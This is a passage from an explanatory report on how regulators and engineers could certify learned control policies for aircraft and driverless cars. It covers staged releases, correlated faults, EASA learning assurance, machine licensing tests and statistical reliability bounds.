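1 − e^(−λH)

This reaches 95 per cent when H is about 3/λ. A fault that causes one failure in 10,000 hours therefore takes 30,000 hours to find. For 1,000 machines that each work ten hours a day, the figures are:

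| Share of fleet updated | Days for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Average failures during 38 more days of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 30 | 4 |
| 100% | 3 | 38 |

Somebody has to suffer the failure that reveals the fault, however small the first release is. A staged release reduces the number of failures that follow while engineers look for the cause. It also limits how many machines a common trigger can stop at once, to ten instead of 1,000. But it delays the update, which is serious if the update corrects another dangerous fault.

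Detecting a fault in an update takes longer if the old version sometimes fails in the same way. Suppose the old version fails once every 10,000 hours on average and the update doubles that rate. In 100,000 hours, the old version would average 10 failures and would have 16 or more only 5 per cent of the time. The update would have 16 or more about 84 per cent of the time. A test that flags an update at 16 failures would therefore miss the doubled rate about one time in six, even though it runs for ten times the old version's average time between failures.

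Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came over about seven weeks, which at two million miles a week is one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, an update installed on 5 per cent of the fleet would have had to run for about 36 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one citation. Citations are also a poor way to detect a fault, because they cover only the violations that somebody reported and police pursued. Waymo's chief safety officer said in Blad's article that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Engineers could run the old and new software on recordings of these encounters and look for any in which the new version moves off early.

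The fault in Cruise's cars was too rare to find by waiting for a collision. Even if it caused one collision every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Driving that far would take 5 per cent of a fleet the size of Waymo's in 2025 nearly six years. To find the fault sooner, somebody would have had to think of a pedestrian lying in front of the car and test for it.

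### Returning to the previous version

A machine can keep its previous policy in memory and return to it automatically if failures exceed a limit. The switch has to wait until the machine is between jobs, because the old policy might handle a half-finished manoeuvre badly. Reverting also loses the update's improvements. The system needs a failure it can measure, such as a hard landing, and an alarm based on collisions would not have detected the problem with the school buses.

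In November 2025, Airbus told the operators of about 6,000 A320-family aircraft to correct a flight-control computer after one aircraft unexpectedly pitched down. Intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. On most of the aircraft, engineers fixed the fault by reinstalling the previous version of the software by hand, which took a few hours per aircraft.

### Would different policies fail differently?

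An operator could also run several policies, hoping that they would not all have the same fault. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

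Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable, each failing on about one input in 1,400 on average. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

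Diversity still helped. In a further analysis of the same programs, Knight and Leveson found that groups of three deciding by majority vote failed about 19 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been hundreds of times more reliable.

Learned policies probably share even more faults, because policies trained on the same fleet's records all lack examples of the same rare winds. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found on one set of tests that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. To get different faults, an operator would need different training data or sensors as well as different networks. Voting is also awkward for movements, because if one policy steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, the average of the two steers into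 the obstacle.

An operator could instead give each half of the fleet its own policy. Suppose each policy has a separate fault with a 0.001 probability each day of stopping every machine that runs it. The fleet still averages one machine failure a day, but a fault now usually stops 500 machines at once instead of 1,000, and these stoppages happen about twice as often. This helps an airline that can keep flying with half its aircraft. It hurts a city whose tow trucks can handle only 50 cars, because 500 stopped cars would overwhelm them too, and this would happen more often. The operator must also test two policies, and each learns from only half the fleet's experience unless they share data, which would make their faults more alike.

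## What do safety regulators require of learned behaviour today?

Aviation regulators have not yet finished any rules specifically for learned behaviour. Their draft rules allow evidence about the training data and the trained model in place of the detailed chain of requirements that ordinary software needs. So far, this applies only to models that stop learning before they enter service. The matching draft industry standard also excludes the most safety-critical functions. Driverless cars already carry passengers under rules that rely much more on the manufacturer's own argument that the vehicle is safe.

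### From requirement to code to test

Aircraft makers usually follow two industry guidelines. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes ARP4754B (2023) for the aircraft and its systems. The American standards body RTCA publishes DO-178C (2011) for the software. Regulators accept both as ways to show that a design meets the law.

Engineers start by asking what would happen if a function failed. The worse the effect, the more thorough their work has to be:

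| Effect of a failure | Highest acceptable average rate per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | every decision, showing that each condition in it matters by itself |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | every outcome of every decision |
| Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | every statement in the code |

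Level D covers failures with minor effects, and Level E covers those with no effect. The rates apply to equipment that breaks down at random. Engineers don't assign a rate to a programming mistake, because it causes a failure every time the right conditions arise. For software, the level determines how much checking it gets.

Engineers then divide each system requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code from them. The FAA's rule of adding half the gust factor to the approach speed needs only one line of code, and a test can check the result with simple arithmetic. Engineers must also test what the software does if the wind sensor sends an impossible number or nothing at all. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification covers abnormal conditions like these as well as normal operation.

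At levels A to C, reviewers check that every requirement traces to code and a test, and that every line of code traces back to a requirement. Engineers can find behaviour that nobody asked for by deriving tests from the requirements and measuring which lines the tests run. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may not belong there.

### Deciding to abandon a landing

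The Flight Safety Foundation publishes criteria for a stable approach. By 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather, the aeroplane should be on the correct path, descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute and flying no more than 20 knots above its reference landing speed. Otherwise the crew should abandon the landing and climb away. A programmer could code these limits as easily as the gust rule.

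But an approach that is stable at 500 feet can still go wrong at 30 feet. A gust may lift a wing, or the aeroplane may float without touching down. The pilot has to judge whether enough runway remains and whether the next few seconds will make things better or worse. Climbing away has risks too, since jet engines take several seconds to go from idle to full thrust.

The Foundation found that crews abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Some of the crews who continued were ignoring a sensible limit, while others may have judged correctly that they could land safely. An engineer therefore can't get the right answers just by coding the limits or copying the crews.

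Under ARP4754B, engineers must validate their requirements, which means showing that they are correct and complete. For a tacit skill, they have no way to show that the list is complete. For example, "abandon the landing if a safe touchdown is no longer likely" is a good requirement, but it is not specific enough to code from. A team could add more specific requirements, such as a maximum height for a bounce, but would find another to add after each new incident.

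Developers could nominally trace every weight in a neural network to a requirement by writing the requirements after training, such as "Weight 4,071 shall be 0.182." But nobody could say whether those requirements were right. The early flying clones were better in this respect, because an engineer can at least read and judge the rules in a short decision tree.

Measuring which lines of code have run during testing is also much less useful for a neural network. Even the Delft racing drone's small policy had more than 8,000 weights between its three layers, but a short loop of code can do all the multiplication, and a single test runs the whole loop. One landing in calm air could therefore run nearly every statement in the software without showing how it handles gusts.

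*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, locates the problem in the low-level design, which the machine produces during training. Engineers cannot trace that design directly to what the function is for, but they can still write requirements for the function as a whole, such as how accurate it must be and where it must work.

### The W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed learning assurance to fill this gap. The agency reasoned that assurance should shift to the data and the learning itself, and that the main difficulty is guaranteeing good performance on data the model has never seen (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera-based systems for aircraft. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), their two joint projects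 examined every step of what they called the W-shaped process.

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. The W adds another V for the data and training:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned part, including its accuracy and the conditions in which it must work.
2. They collect, label and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, tuning and final testing.
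3. They choose a type of network and train it.
4. They test whether the trained model works on new data and tolerates disturbances.
5. They convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test the converted model on that computer and check the results against the requirements from step 1.

One of the worked examples in EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, is a camera system that guides a pilot to a runway. The example is convenient because surveyors can measure a runway's exact position.

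The operational domain for such a system might specify the wind, light, visibility and types of runway. Suppose engineers divide wind speed into 10 bands, wind direction into 12, visibility into five, light into four, aircraft weight into five and runway slope into three, which gives 36,000 combinations. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft making four landings a day would record 36,000 landings in nine days, but most would fall into the same few thousand combinations. There might be none in a strong crosswind and heavy rain at night. The engineers would have to collect or simulate more data, or exclude those conditions and make sure the system detects them.

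Engineers also have to show generalisation, meaning that the model works on cases it was not trained on. They can measure

generalisation gap = error on new cases − error on training cases

If the system misplaces the runway by an average of half a metre in its training images and two metres in new ones, the gap between the two errors is 1.5 metres. The new images must not be near-copies of the training images. A camera that takes 30 images a second during the last minute of 100 landings produces 180,000 images, but neighbouring images are almost identical. If engineers divided them at random between training and testing, nearly every test image would have a close copy in the training set. They should instead keep whole flights, and preferably whole airports, for the final test.

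Robustness means that a small disturbance to the input, such as a raindrop on the lens, causes only a small change in the output. Engineers can write this as

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every disturbance d no larger than ε

where f is the model and x is the image. They can try many disturbances or, for some small networks, prove the limit mathematically.

The converted model needs its own tests because it may not behave exactly like the trained one. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the aircraft's computer stores each in 8 bits, which allows 256 values about 0.0078 apart. Rounding can then change a weight by up to 0.0039. A unit that multiplies 64 inputs, each between −1 and 1, by their weights and adds the results could be wrong by up to 64 × 0.0039 = 0.25. The errors usually cancel to some extent, but engineers have to run both versions on the same cases to find out how much the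 outputs differ.

### How much of the problem this solves

The maker shows that the system was working in conditions it had been tested for, rather than showing which rule produced an output. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, EASA calls the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability and accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system.

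Someone still has to decide which conditions belong on the list. This is easier than listing the right responses, because engineers can learn which winds matter from meteorology and accident reports, without asking pilots to explain their skill. But if they overlook a condition, such as turbulence from a row of trees, the data can look complete when it is not. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers have had no further guidance on defining the domain, and proposes a standard table for doing so.

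Learning assurance suits perception better than judgement because correct labels are harder to define for tacit skills. EASA wants correct data. The correct answer for finding a runway is a measured position, but there may be no agreed answer on when to abandon a landing. If a pilot continued in a gust and landed safely, three out of five instructors might still say that the pilot should have climbed away. Engineers could record the disagreement. They could also label each landing by its outcome, but a lucky landing would then count as a good decision.

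### European rules in autumn 2026

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. At Level 1 they assist people, and at Level 2 they can act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 they work with little or no human intervention in real time. A display that helps a pilot find the runway would be Level 1. A learned autopilot that landed while a pilot supervised would probably be Level 2, and the same autopilot with nobody supervising would be Level 3. These levels are separate from software levels A to E.

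Three documents set out most of the proposed approach:

| Document | Status | Learning covered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal published 10 November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Levels 1 and 2, with no learning in operation |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft published 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning | Guidance only |
| SAE and EUROCAE's ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft due 31 December 2026 | Supervised | No learning in operation, and nothing above level C |

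Supervised learning trains a model on examples with known answers, as behavioural cloning does. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without such answers.

A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft on which EASA invites comments. This one responds to the EU's AI Act of 2024 and covers assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for the project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA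 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

EASA (2026) extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August. The extension is relevant to machines that learn by practice. As a concept paper, the document is not binding, but it shows manufacturers what EASA is likely to ask for.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes a proposal to credit safety benefits, under which EASA could lower a system's required assurance by one level if the system clearly made flying safer overall. A good argument for this is that a warning system delayed by five years prevents no collisions in the meantime. But the maker would have to estimate the benefit before the system had been in service for long. The reduction would also not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would do little for a policy that lands an airliner.

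SAE and EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324 for use alongside the existing guidelines, ARP4754B and DO-178C. It treats the model and the processing of its data as a single "machine learning constituent", so that the rest of the aircraft can follow those guidelines. By August 2025, the two organisations had received about 1,800 comments in one ballot and were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the responsible committee, *WG-114*, now gives the end of December as the target. The committee's study of what reinforcement learning would need is due to finish in June 2027.

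The draft would permit the kind of learning used in a model trained to copy a pilot and then frozen, but not the reinforcement learning used to train Swift's policy. Even the copying model would not be covered for automatic landing in an airliner. A fault close to the ground can destroy the aircraft, so makers develop the critical parts of automatic landing systems to level A, two levels above the draft's limit.

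### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI is a frozen model, which engineers can test in the form that will fly. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so an aircraft may fly with a policy that nobody has tested. The FAA wants to introduce AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses.

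*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor can take over from the learned system. The FAA released the report in June 2026, but the project behind it ended in September 2024, so it is weak evidence of the agency's current views.

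*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different for now. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may therefore have to prepare some of its evidence twice. The delay to ARP6983/ED-324 matters partly because a shared industry standard would reduce this duplication.

### Pilots' objection to opaque systems

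The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It wants AI to meet the same standards as every other system on the aircraft, and wants people to remain the only decision-makers.

EASA replied in the same article that it is proposing explainability, human oversight and monitoring in service. It also intends to limit how critical the first systems can be and to forbid them from learning in operation. On explainability, it says that pilots need enough information, at the right moment, to use the system safely, while engineers and accident investigators need much more technical detail.

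A pilot could not read an explanation during the landing flare and still have time to act. The system would have to warn the pilot earlier, for example by showing during the approach that the wind was outside its tested range. This would help the pilot decide whether to rely on the system but would not explain why it moved the elevator, so EASA's answer meets only part of the objection.

It is reasonable for regulators to require more evidence for a network than for a pilot, even though they license pilots who can't explain their own flare either. An examiner who watches a pilot land well can infer a good deal about landings the examiner has not seen, because human pilots resemble one another and their usual mistakes are familiar. A network that lands equally well may depend on something no person would notice, such as the colour of the grass beside one runway.

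That doesn't mean the evidence has to be an explanation. Software can produce a plausible but wrong account of how a network reached a decision. An explanation is useful evidence if engineers can test it. For example, if the software indicates that the network relied on the runway's edges, they can hide the edges and see whether the landing changes.

### What regulators have approved

Daedalean once planned to get level C approval in 2023 for a camera system that detects other aircraft and alerts the pilot. Its published plan also included landing guidance in 2023 and, in 2024, an upgrade to level B that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing.

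Those dates passed, and so did later ones. Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (2024) reported that EASA's framework would allow a first Level 1 approval in 2025. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun warning systems as the probable first candidates, followed by traffic detection.

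As of September 2026, neither EASA nor the manufacturers seem to have announced any of these approvals. One small company's difficulties may have contributed to the delay, along with the unfinished rules. The leading candidates only alert a pilot, and none of them performs a pilot's manual skills. Learned controllers have flown an F-16 and a Gripen, but on military test flights, which don't count as civil certification. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035.

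Applicants can seek certification before the rules are final. EASA has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a new feature of one product. The FAA records questions about such features in "issue papers", and wrote one for Daedalean's system in 2022. This gives regulators practice on real products, but each applicant has to negotiate much of what it must show.

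### Rules for driverless cars

Some road rules do specify behaviour exactly. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to contact, in seconds, is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the warning needed to remove that difference by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. If v is 10, or 36 km/h, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. A tester can check this without knowing whether the software is learned.

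City driving involves too many situations to cover in this way, so UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. A company might claim that its cars stop for school buses and support this with separate claims about detecting the flashing lights, choosing to stop and staying stopped. The evidence could include test results, simulations and road records. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it and monitoring after release.

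The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 requires a manufacturer to show that a fully automated vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities audit the company's safety management, test the vehicle before approving it and receive reports of incidents afterwards. A UN draft covering all kinds of automated driving systems takes a similar approach, centred on a safety case. The United States does not require federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, while states such as California issue permits for driverless operation. NHTSA can seek a recall if a defect appears, as it did with the cars that passed school buses.

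The EU regulation suggests a target of one death in 10 million hours of operation. Aviation's figure of one in a billion flight hours is a hundred times lower because it applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. Regulators assumed about 100 such kinds when they chose it, which adds up to one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. The risk to one person on board is therefore about the same under both targets. But a single aircraft failure can kill more people, which is one reason for aviation regulators to demand more evidence before a system enters service.

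A safety case can include evidence that doesn't fit a list of requirements, so it suits a tacit skill. But the people who write it usually want the product approved, and may look harder for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and did not identify the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment to guard against such bias, although the assessor may work for the same company.

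## What evidence could show that a learned skill is safe?

No single kind of evidence is enough to show that a learned skill is safe. Examiners can watch a machine fly, as they watch a pilot, but it may fail in ways they would not think to test. Long service can show that failures are rare, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 1,000 years to show that they are rare enough for airliner certification. Engineers can prove that a small network never breaks a stated limit, but they can't state everything that good flying involves. Together, these kinds of evidence can support a function whose failure would do limited harm, but not yet a learned policy that could destroy an airliner by itself.

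### How regulators license pilots

Airline pilots in the United States need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires them to be at least 23 and have 1,500 hours of flying experience. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) extended this requirement to first officers, though some pilots can qualify with fewer hours. Candidates also take a practical test. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency*, lists eight test areas for aeroplanes, including take-offs and landings, stall prevention and emergencies. Under the rule on recurrent checks, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, captains must have passed a proficiency check within the past 12 months in the type of aircraft they fly. They must also meet a further requirement every six months, which they have traditionally been able to do through simulator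 training.

A pilot's practical test is very short given what passing it allows the pilot to do. A pilot who botched 45 per cent of landings would still have a 5 per cent chance of making five good ones in a row, so five good landings would be poor evidence of skill if the examiner knew nothing else.

An examiner can rely on the ways in which human pilots resemble one another. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, by De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, argues that society presumes, "rightly or wrongly", that people have the common sense to behave well in situations the driving test did not cover, and that automated vehicles probably should not be given the same presumption. Military flying also relies on this presumption about people. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of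 Maryland thesis, describes qualifying a naval pilot as "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer trusts the pilot's decisions when something unusual happens.

Minimum ages serve a similar purpose. A 12-year-old who drives perfectly still can't get a licence, because age stands in for maturity, which the test doesn't measure. It is unclear what could stand in for maturity in a network. One candidate is the quality of the engineering behind it, which learning assurance is largely an attempt to measure.

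### Driving tests for machines

Researchers have proposed licensing tests for machines. Degroat (2015) reported in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued for testing driverless cars because their sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so their driving will too. Henry Liu, also at Michigan, later proposed a national test. He told Fortune (2024) that a company ready for large-scale service should find a basic test easy, but accepted that no test could prevent every crash. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar exams may build trust better than technical checklists. They may be right, but an exam could also lead the public to trust a system that they shouldn't.

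In some ways a machine is easier to examine than a person. Examiners can put a policy through 10,000 simulated landings overnight, and the result applies to every aircraft with the same policy, body and sensors. But if examiners published 500 test landings, the maker could train a policy that handled those 500 and little else, so each exam would need new conditions.

Teenagers in many places first get a restricted licence, which lets them practise in easy conditions. Fortune (2015) reported the objection that this approach doesn't suit driverless cars because driving in good weather doesn't make a car better in bad weather, although machine learning could change that. The objection is right about a frozen model, which does not improve during the restricted period, but the authorities still learn about the model. This is the main purpose of the staged licences that the Institute for Defense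 Analyses proposed to the US Air Force.

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, so it may hit trees or buildings. Its first licence would cover only light winds over flat ground. Later licences would add stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and the last would allow general use. Most of the testing would be done in a simulator that runs the drone's actual software. A system that kept learning would have to requalify periodically.

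Tate and colleagues also proposed marking such tests with a "normative oracle", which consists of a standard of good behaviour, a way of comparing the machine's behaviour with it, and a score. This suits tacit skill because judging a result is often easier than prescribing an action. A programmer who can't say which path through rough ground is best can still write down that getting stuck is bad. Where nobody can write down even a simple standard like that, human experts can mark the tests.

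These additions partly answer the objection about what people share. Examiners no longer have to assume that a network that handles light winds will handle gusts, because they test it in gusts before licensing it for them. But they can only test conditions that somebody has thought of or that the simulator happens to produce. A network that relied on the colour of the grass beside the runway could pass every stage if the simulator always drew the same grass.

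### What a failure-free record supports

Statistical testing replaces the examiner's judgement with a count of failures. By the formula used earlier for staged releases, a policy with independent failures at a constant rate of λ per hour has a chance of e^(−λN) of flying N hours without one. After a clean record of N hours, engineers can reject any rate that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they cannot reject is given by

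e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20/N ≈ 3/N

A clean record of N hours therefore supports, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of no more than about 3/N. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The table applies the rule to aviation's target rates, with each aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year:

| Effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
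|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | less than a day |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A single failure during testing would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The hours also count as evidence only for the version of the policy used in those flights.

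Working at NASA in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also showed that two apparent shortcuts fail. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, still need far too much testing. Running several separately written programs helps enough only if their faults are independent, and in the missile-interceptor experiment described earlier they were not. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini added other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice, and concluded that even the combination was not enough to establish such high reliability.

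The difficulty arises only at very low failure rates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they just follow a standard instead. The upper rows of the table support this argument. If a learned system only advises the pilot and its failures would have no worse than major effects, an operator could test it in a few weeks.

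### Why a frozen network has a failure rate at all

A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, so it may seem odd to give it a probability of failure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains that the probability comes from the inputs:

probability of failure = Σ (probability of input x, for every x the network gets wrong)

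A test record is evidence only about places and seasons like those it covers. Suppose a policy always fails in one kind of gust. If that gust occurs on one landing in 10,000 at one airport and one in 500 at a windier airport, the policy fails 20 times as often at the windier one.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment limits the learned part's chance of missing a sign to about 2 in 10,000, and the system has 12 camera images in which to find it. Suppose it must detect the sign in at least six of the 12 images, and it misses the sign in any one image 10 per cent of the time. If the misses were independent, it would miss only one sign in 20,000. But if the misses came from dirt that hid the sign in all 12 images, it would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Engineers therefore have to test whole sequences as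 well as single images.

A typical robotics experiment can establish little about how reliable a skill is. In the phone-packing experiment, the best policy succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, or 98.3 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 94 to 99.5 per cent, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from one in 17 to one in 220. That interval also assumes that the trials were independent, which they may not have been, because only two robots performed them.

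### What prior evidence adds

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and a well-founded belief can reduce the testing they need. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, considered how to use an expert's claim cautiously. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a policy fails on no more than one landing in 100,000. The expert has said nothing about the other 1 per cent, so a cautious assessor assumes that the policy would then fail every time. The chance of failure on the next landing is at most

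0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

On its own, the expert's strong claim supports a failure chance no better than one in 100. But a few successful landings rule out a policy that always fails, and further landings rule out policies that fail less often. After 1,000 landings without a failure, the worst case that still fits the expert's belief is about a 1.4 in 100,000 chance of failure on the next landing. Without the expert's belief, the same 1,000 landings would support a failure chance no better than 3 in 1,000.

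Most of that improvement comes from the expert's figure of 99 per cent, so it is justified only if the expert has good grounds for that figure. An engineer judging a conventional landing system can draw on decades of records from similar systems. Nobody has a comparable record for learned landing policies, and an expert who based the figure only on good test results would be counting those results twice.

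### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce landings much faster than an airline can, and engineers can skip the easy ones. Suppose severe gusts occur on one landing in 10,000, and the policy fails in one severe gust in 100. If engineers simulated ordinary landings at random, they would need about 100 million to see 100 failures. If they simulate only severe gusts, they need 10,000. They then multiply the failure rate they find by how often such gusts occur:

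1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million

This is a simple case of importance sampling. More generally, engineers choose dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, and correct for it by giving each failure a weight:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the simulated landings that fail

Here n is the number of simulated landings, p(x) is how often conditions x occur in reality, and q(x) is how often the engineers chose them.

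Splitting is useful when nobody knows which conditions are dangerous. Engineers simulate 1,000 landings and save the moments at which the aeroplane has drifted 2 metres from the centreline. They restart from those moments with new random gusts, count how many landings drift 4 metres, and repeat the process with larger drifts until the aeroplane leaves the runway. If one run in ten reaches each new stage, six stages give an estimated probability of 1 in a million from about 6,000 runs.

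Liu's group at Michigan trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for a driverless car. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that this made safety testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times as fast as testing by ordinary driving. That speed-up would reduce 3 billion hours to between 30,000 and 3 million.

However, those hours would be evidence about the simulator. If severe gusts are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the failure rate is ten times their estimate. If the simulator cannot produce some kind of gust, no amount of sampling will find the failures it causes. The Delft racing drone's simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates badly, and the crash rates it got wrong were a few per cent or more. Engineers have much less real data for checking a predicted failure rate of one in a billion.

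### What the driverless-car record shows

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles for us to apply these statistics to them. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The 3/N rule gives the same figure. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites the paper as an argument that policymakers will need other measures.

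*A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026. Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety, calls this "somewhat better" than the human rate. Waymo's rate is 1.0 death per 100 million miles, but with so few deaths the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6. The record is therefore consistent with a service nine times as safe as the average driver or three times as dangerous. The national average also includes country roads and drunk drivers, and a count of deaths does not show who caused the crashes.

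Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected after fewer miles. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is much stronger evidence than the data on deaths, although it comes from the company and depends on how well the researchers matched the human drivers to Waymo's routes.

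A good average safety record can still hide a particular fault. Bauranov argues that comparing driverless cars with human drivers can obscure failures specific to machines, and that companies are repeating one another's failures of this kind. Eight months after the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along, scraping five parked cars. In both cases, the car moved after a collision when it should have stayed still. In aviation, the FAA can order every operator to correct an unsafe condition that one of them discovers. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have the same power over driverless cars.

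He also wants companies to report near misses, emergency braking and remote takeovers, which federal crash reports leave out. If near misses were 100 times as common as crashes, engineers could estimate the near-miss rate from a hundredth of the mileage they would need to estimate the crash rate. To convert one rate into the other, they would have to assume that the ratio stays the same across software versions. They would also need complete reports, but Cruise's first report of its crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

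### Proving that a network keeps within a limit

A test covers one input, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody has tried. Take a tiny network that turns a drift of x metres into a rudder movement in degrees:

rudder = 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

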